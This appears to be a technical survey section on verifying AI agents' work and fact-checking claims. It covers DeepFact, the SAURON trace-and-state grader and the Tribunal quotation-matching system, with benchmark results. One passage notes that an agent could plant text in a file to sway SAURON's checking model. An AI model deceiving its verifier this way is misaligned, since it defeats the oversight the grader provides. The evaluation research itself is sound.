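Developers usually judge an automatic checker by how often it agrees with people, but people also make mistakes on these reports. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in reports on their own research questions. The claims included hidden test items with known answers. Some were well-supported sentences, and most were real sentences that the researchers had made wrong, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test items correctly.

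In the published test set, 120 of the 143 hidden items contained a planted error, so a person who marked everything as unsupported would have scored 84%. The experts' measured accuracy therefore mostly reflects how often they miss a subtle error, and it could be higher on an ordinary mix of claims. The task was also harder than checking a citation, because the experts had to compare each claim with the wider scientific literature. Huang and colleagues chose this standard because checking only citations would skip uncited claims and accept outdated or selectively chosen sources.

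The experts did much better when they had an AI agent's evidence to assess. In three further rounds, an agent gave its own verdict on each claim with evidence, and the expert decided whether to change the label. Accuracy on the test items rose to 90.9%. The experts corrected their own mistake on 22.4% of the items when the agent was right, and a wrong agent misled them on 2.8%. When both the expert and the agent had been wrong, no expert found the right answer on review, so the improvement probably came from the agents' evidence rather than the extra time.

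Building the full benchmark of 944 claims this way took more than 400 hours of expert work. The experts spent about two-thirds of their time on the test set in the first round. The researchers' own checking agent, DeepFact-Eval, reached 83.4% accuracy on the finished test set with GPT-4.1, at $1.16 per claim, or about $350 for a report with 300 claims. Checking ten related claims together reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%. Versions of the same agent had supplied the arguments in two of the three review rounds, so the final labels may be biased in its favour.

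## SAURON and the Tribunal: combining exact checks with model judgement

Code can check some claims in a research report, but others need a model, so a system has to decide which check to use for each claim. Two systems from late 2026 combine code and models in different ways. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents SAURON, which grades the work of AI agents. The Tribunal, whose quotation-matching rule came up earlier, checks public claims like those that fact-checking organisations investigate.

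### How SAURON checks a claim

SAURON evaluates whether an agent met each criterion on a list. It uses both the trace, which is the log of the agent's messages and tool calls, and the state, which is what exists when the agent finishes, such as files and stored values.

In one example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies that it has updated the report. Its trace has 51 events. The list has 30 criteria, including that the stored savings goal is $20,000 and that the Amazon total in the report matches the account data.

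1. *Investigate.* A model searches the trace and state with small queries and proposes claims that bear on a criterion.
2. *Label.* The model gives each claim one of 12 evidence types and a locator, the address of its source. The claim that the savings goal is $20,000 has the type state_value_match and the locator budget.house_fund.goal.
3. *Fetch.* Code retrieves the content at that address again, regardless of what the model reported finding there. If it can't retrieve anything, it rejects the claim. This happens to a claim that the agent emailed the report.
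4. *Check.* Code compares exact claims with the source. Other claims go to a faithfulness checker, a separate model call that sees only the claim and the fetched content. One such claim is that the report blames February's overspending on one-off Amazon purchases.
5. *Decide.* The investigating model proposes a verdict, which stands only if verified claims support it. The report gives the Amazon total as $1,147 and the account data give $1,832.48, so the agent failed that criterion.

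The locator does the same job as a binding. If a claim fails, the investigating model gets the reason and can submit a corrected version.

Code checks only a few kinds of fact directly, such as whether the agent called a tool, which of two events came first, and what value is stored at an address. It normally requires values to be equal, but in free text it accepts the expected words anywhere in the stored text, so "paid" matches a note that reads "unpaid". To confirm that the agent never called a tool, code goes through every recorded call, because a search could miss one.

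The faithfulness checker receives at most 12,000 characters, so it gets only the beginning and end of a longer source. It may therefore reject a claim whose support is in the middle.

SAURON gives each criterion one of two verdicts, met or unmet. If the investigation runs out of budget, the criterion counts as unmet, with a marker that evidence is missing. Anyone who ignores the marker can't tell unresolved criteria from failed ones.

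### Which parts of SAURON matter

Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on 100 long tasks attempted by a personal-assistant agent. People had judged the agent's work on 2,586 criteria and found that it failed about 30% of them. All the verifiers in the table used GPT-5.6 Sol. F1 measures how well each verifier detected the failed criteria.

| Verifier | What it can inspect | F1 | Failures missed | False alarms | Total cost |
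|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | State and trace | 0.96 | 21 | 44 | $298 |
| Gandalf | State | 0.92 | 43 | 78 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Changes in the state | 0.92 | 60 | 64 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | The agent's final reply | 0.65 | 131 | 557 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | State and trace | 0.52 | 111 | 1,093 | $235 |

SAURON cost about 12 cents per criterion. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model, the whole run cost $7.80 and F1 was still 0.91, though the number of errors doubled to 131.

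Part of SAURON's lead over Gandalf comes from access to the trace. SAURON scored 0.97 to Gandalf's 0.90 on criteria about how the agent worked, and 0.96 to 0.93 on criteria about the result, where the trace matters less. Access alone is not enough, since Agent-as-a-Judge can also read the trace and did worst.

To find out what each part contributes, the researchers removed or replaced one at a time and measured the effect on 860 decisions:

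| Change to SAURON | Change in F1 | Cost compared with full system |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the trace | −0.15 | 100% |
| No faithfulness checker | −0.03 | 66% |
| No checking of claims at all | −0.03 | 60% |
| Exact claims go to the model instead of code | 0.00 | 101% |
| Whole trace in the prompt, no searching | +0.01 | 303% |

Removing the trace probably caused a larger loss here than it would in ordinary use, because 354 of the 860 decisions came from a test with planted faults, many of which are visible only in the trace.

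Removing the faithfulness checker had a smaller effect, but the fall in F1 from 0.96 to 0.93 is still a large increase in errors for a system this accurate. Comparing exact claims in code made no measurable difference. Such claims were rare in the test, and GPT-5.6 Sol handled them well. This result doesn't show that a model can replace code for financial tables, where a checker has to compare many similar figures and may have to calculate.

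The planted-fault test has 637 pairs of recorded tasks. In each pair, one version contains a fault, such as a missing value that a tool had reported saving, and the other is clean. SAURON gave the right verdict on 97% of the faulty versions and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean ones. When Gandalf also received the full trace, its rates were 74% and 7%.

SAURON was worst at detecting faults in the order of events. Its detection rate for these faults exceeded its false-alarm rate by 69 percentage points, compared with at least 90 for every other kind of fault. Code can compare two positions in a log without error, so the mistakes probably arose when the model chose which events to compare or interpreted the criterion.

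Differences in interpretation also caused most of SAURON's 65 disagreements with the human labels in the main test. In 48 of them, SAURON applied a criterion more strictly than the annotators did. For example, it failed a report that gave a billing date of only "May 22" because the criterion required May 22, 2026. The researchers counted only three disagreements that were not about how to interpret the criterion.

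The test does not show how well SAURON would work against an agent trained to deceive it. Sanayei and colleagues warn that an agent could write text into a file to influence the checking model. Fetching the file again would not help, because the text would really be in the file.

### How the Tribunal reaches a verdict

SAURON's investigating model proposes the verdict. In the Tribunal, code derives it from findings that two models, or two calls to the same model, agree on:

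1. *Propose.* Two roles, the Advocate and the Challenger, read the claim and the passages separately. Each submits findings, which are quotations said to support or refute the claim. The Challenger's instructions are to look for counter-evidence and missing qualifications.
2. *Match.* Code discards quotations that are not in the cited passage.
3. *Audit.* A third role, the Auditor, reads the claim, the passages and the quotations, but is not told whether the proposer thought they supported or refuted the claim. It decides whether they show the claim to be true, false or neither.
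4. *Admit.* Code admits a finding if the Auditor's reading matches the proposer's, the quotations cover the whole claim, and no rule blocks the inference.
5. *Derive.* The verdict is "supported" if every admitted finding supports the claim, "refuted" if every one refutes it, and "conflicting" if there are some of each. With no admitted findings, the Tribunal abstains.

A final model call writes an explanation but cannot change the verdict.

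Xu, Li and Sheng published a related system, GAVEL, in 2026. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, GAVEL requires debating models to tie each part of a claim to evidence, and code checks the identifiers and quotations. Finally, a judging model selects the evidence and the verdict.

A model's verdict can contradict its own reading of the evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The retrieved passage said that the holiday honours those contributions. The model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Deriving the verdict in code prevents this kind of error at the last step, though the Auditor could still make one when it records its reading.

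### The Tribunal against a single judge

Pavlíček and colleagues compared the Tribunal with simpler methods on 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that professional fact-checkers have investigated. Every method received the same passages for each claim, usually eight. Some were the annotators' answers to questions about the claim, and the rest came from other claims. The correct verdict was "supported" for 105 claims, "refuted" for 105, "not enough information" for 45 and "conflicting" for 45.

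| Method | Correct of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One 9-billion-parameter (9B) judge | 186 | 3,754 |
| One 27B judge | 156 | 3,824 |
| Majority of five 9B judgements | 196 | 18,678 |
| 9B Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,244 |
| 9B judge, corrected by the 9B Tribunal | 195 | About 21,000 |

In the last row, the Tribunal's verdict replaces the judge's whenever the Tribunal reaches one. This corrected 16 of the judge's mistakes and overturned seven of its correct verdicts, raising accuracy by about three percentage points (95% interval: zero to six). Asking the same judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, worked just as well and used a similar number of tokens. The experiment gives no reason to prefer the Tribunal for accuracy, but the Tribunal does provide quotations that a person can inspect.

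The Tribunal on its own got between 153 and 164 claims right across six versions with different combinations of models. The 9B version abstained on 132 claims, and the single judge had been right on 63 of those. When the six versions reached a verdict, it was correct 77% to 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the 9B judge's definite verdicts. About one in five of the Tribunal's verdicts was wrong, even though code had matched the quotations and a second reading had confirmed the finding.

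The 27B judge did worse than the 9B one mainly because it answered "not enough information" more often. One claim named two men who had thrown bacon at a mosque and received eight months in jail. The passage described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, as the annotators had, while the 27B judge answered "not enough information". The larger model was right under strict entailment, because no passage connected the names to the crime. The ranking of the two judges therefore depends partly on how much background the annotators assumed.

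It also provides little evidence about current frontier models, because the researchers ran small open models in compressed form with reasoning switched off. They had developed the prompts on the 9B model.

The choice of Auditor affected the Tribunal's outcomes far more than the choice of proposers. Versions with the same Auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims, compared with 72% to 75% for versions with the same proposers but Auditors of different sizes. In practice, the Tribunal works much like a second judge that reads selected quotations.

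Using an Auditor from another model family did not make its errors more independent. As single judges, the 27B Qwen model and Google's Gemma were both wrong on 124 claims, and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

### Why the two sets of scores differ

SAURON's F1 of 0.96 and the Tribunal's 164 correct verdicts out of 300 come from very different tasks. SAURON checks what happened inside a recorded environment, where a stored value has an exact address and the record largely settles whether a claim is true. The Tribunal's AVeriTeC claims are about the outside world, and the passages are short answers written by annotators. Two people who independently graded SAURON's criteria agreed on 95% of them, so its labels were less open to dispute than those for claims like the one about the mosque.

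SAURON also ran on a much stronger model and only had to choose between two verdicts. Its task was harder in one respect, because it had to find its evidence in long records, while the Tribunal received a few passages that usually included the relevant ones. In an earlier test with archived web pages, the 9B Tribunal could search for more evidence. It got 47 claims right in one set of 100 and 36 in another, three fewer than a single judge each time.

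If a RAG system saved its passages and recorded the bindings, code can fetch the evidence needed to check an answer as easily as SAURON does. Deciding what a passage establishes can still be as hard as it was for the Tribunal.

### What the judging model should see

Both systems withhold information from the model that judges the evidence. SAURON's faithfulness checker doesn't see the investigating model's reasoning, and the Tribunal's Auditor doesn't see the proposed relation. Pavlíček and colleagues hid the relation because earlier research had found that a judging model shifts its judgement towards a score in its prompt, even when it is told to ignore that score.

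Isolated judging takes few resources and probably helps, but neither experiment measured its effect. Sanayei and colleagues removed the faithfulness checker instead of showing it the investigation, and Pavlíček and colleagues changed the models but always hid the relation. A direct test would give the same model the same claims and passages, with and without the proposed verdict.

Isolation also can't supply context missing from the evidence. One claim in the Tribunal test was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A passage written for an unrelated claim included a question about where "this statement" was released, with the answer that it was a prank website called React 365. Both proposers quoted the passage as refuting the claim about vegans, and the 9B Auditor agreed. The quotation was genuine, so the code issued a verdict of "refuted".

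The passage doesn't identify the statement it is about. Evidence, like an atomic claim, needs to make sense on its own. A developer can reduce such errors by storing each passage with its page title and the heading or question above it, and showing these to the judging model.

### Deciding without the evidence

The React 365 error comes from a second test, in which Pavlíček and colleagues removed the annotators' answers and left only passages written for other claims. A checker that relied on the evidence should nearly always have abstained.

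| Method | Claims decided, of 300 | Decisions that matched the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 43 (14%) | 27 |
| 27B judge | 21 (7%) | 17 |
| 9B Tribunal | 38 (13%) | 28 |
| 9B Tribunal with a 27B Auditor | 25 (8%) | 19 |

Between 63% and 81% of these decisions matched the correct label. Random choices between "supported" and "refuted" would have matched about 35% of the time on a typical mix of these claims, so the models were using some information to decide.

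One possible source is memory. AVeriTeC's claims are public, and a model may have seen the claim or its fact-check in training. The judge's prompt told it not to use remembered facts, but a model may not be able to follow such an instruction fully. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. Over several rounds, they asked models for a verdict and the sentences supporting it, deleted those sentences and asked again. The models often kept their verdict and cited an irrelevant sentence or none at all. Deng and colleagues conclude that the models relied more on memory than on the evidence.

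Alternatively, the remaining text may still have supported the verdict. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking datasets often mark enough evidence for a verdict without marking all of it. In the Tribunal test, the remaining passages were on similar topics, and some may have been relevant. Memory alone can't produce a Tribunal verdict, because every verdict needs a quotation, but it could lead a model to treat a weak quotation as proof of a claim already in its memory.

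Pavlíček and colleagues could separate these explanations by asking the same models about the same claims without any passages. If a model gave the same verdicts, memory would be the more likely cause. Memory is less of a concern for SAURON, since no training data would contain a simulated user's savings goal.

Developers can also run this test themselves by giving a checker true claims with unrelated passages and counting how many it accepts. Deng and colleagues use similar pairs to train a model. Each claim appears once with its evidence and once without, and the model learns to answer "not enough information" when the evidence is missing. They report that its verdicts depend more on the evidence than those of a model trained in the ordinary way.

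### Routing claims, and the cost of a wrong route

SAURON routes a claim by the evidence type that the investigating model chose. Code first rejects the claim if its locator doesn't fit that type. For example, a claim about the order of events must cite exactly two events. If an exact check exists, code runs it and rejects the claim if it fails. Passing is enough only if the claim states exactly what the code tested. Otherwise, the claim goes to the faithfulness checker.

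The Tribunal sends every finding to the Auditor, which must label the inference. Code accepts only direct and numerical inferences, and applies extra rules to numerical ones. A model chooses the label in both systems, and a wrong label can lead to the wrong check.

The harm from sending a claim to the wrong checker depends on the type of claim. A model may miss a wrong digit in an exact claim, while code can falsely accept an interpretive claim because some of its words match the source. SAURON without its faithfulness checker gives a rough idea of the harm from the second mistake, because it accepted interpretive claims as soon as code had retrieved their source.

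An exact rule can also block a sound conclusion. The Tribunal test included the claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, while three passages put the share at 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. Three of the single judges refuted the claim. In one version of the Tribunal, the Auditor agreed with both proposers that the figures refuted it, and gave the period as 2017–2020. A rule blocked this finding because there is no period in the claim. All six versions of the Tribunal abstained.

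In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček and colleagues measured the effect of rules in a simpler system, where code checks a single judge's verdict for consistency. The rules lowered accuracy on AVeriTeC by six percentage points, to 65.0%. Across three datasets, the system answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that had a definite answer, even though it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge itself had abstained on 15 of those 33, and the rules had overturned a definite verdict on the other 18.

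Accuracy makes the rules look somewhat worse than they are. In the Labor Day example, the judge had cited no supporting passage, so a rule changed "supported" to "not enough information". Both answers count as wrong, but the second is less likely to mislead a reader.

Code that treats a missing match as a failure can reject many supported claims. Suppose an answer engine makes 1,000 claims, 300 exact and 700 paraphrased, and 95% of each kind are supported. The router mislabels 5% of each kind, so it sends 15 exact claims to the model and 35 paraphrases to a text lookup. On average, fewer than one of the 15 exact claims is false, so little can go wrong there. The lookup finds no match for any of the 35 paraphrases. If a missing match counts as a failure, the system rejects them all, including about 33 that are supported.

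If the lookup instead abstains and passes the 35 claims to the entailment checker, the system avoids most of those errors but makes 35 more model calls. Code should therefore reject a claim only when it has found the corresponding value and that value differs from the claim. SAURON partly achieves this by returning a rejected claim with a reason, so that the investigating model can choose another type. A developer could similarly send the Tribunal's blocked findings to a person or a stronger model, along with the rule that blocked them.
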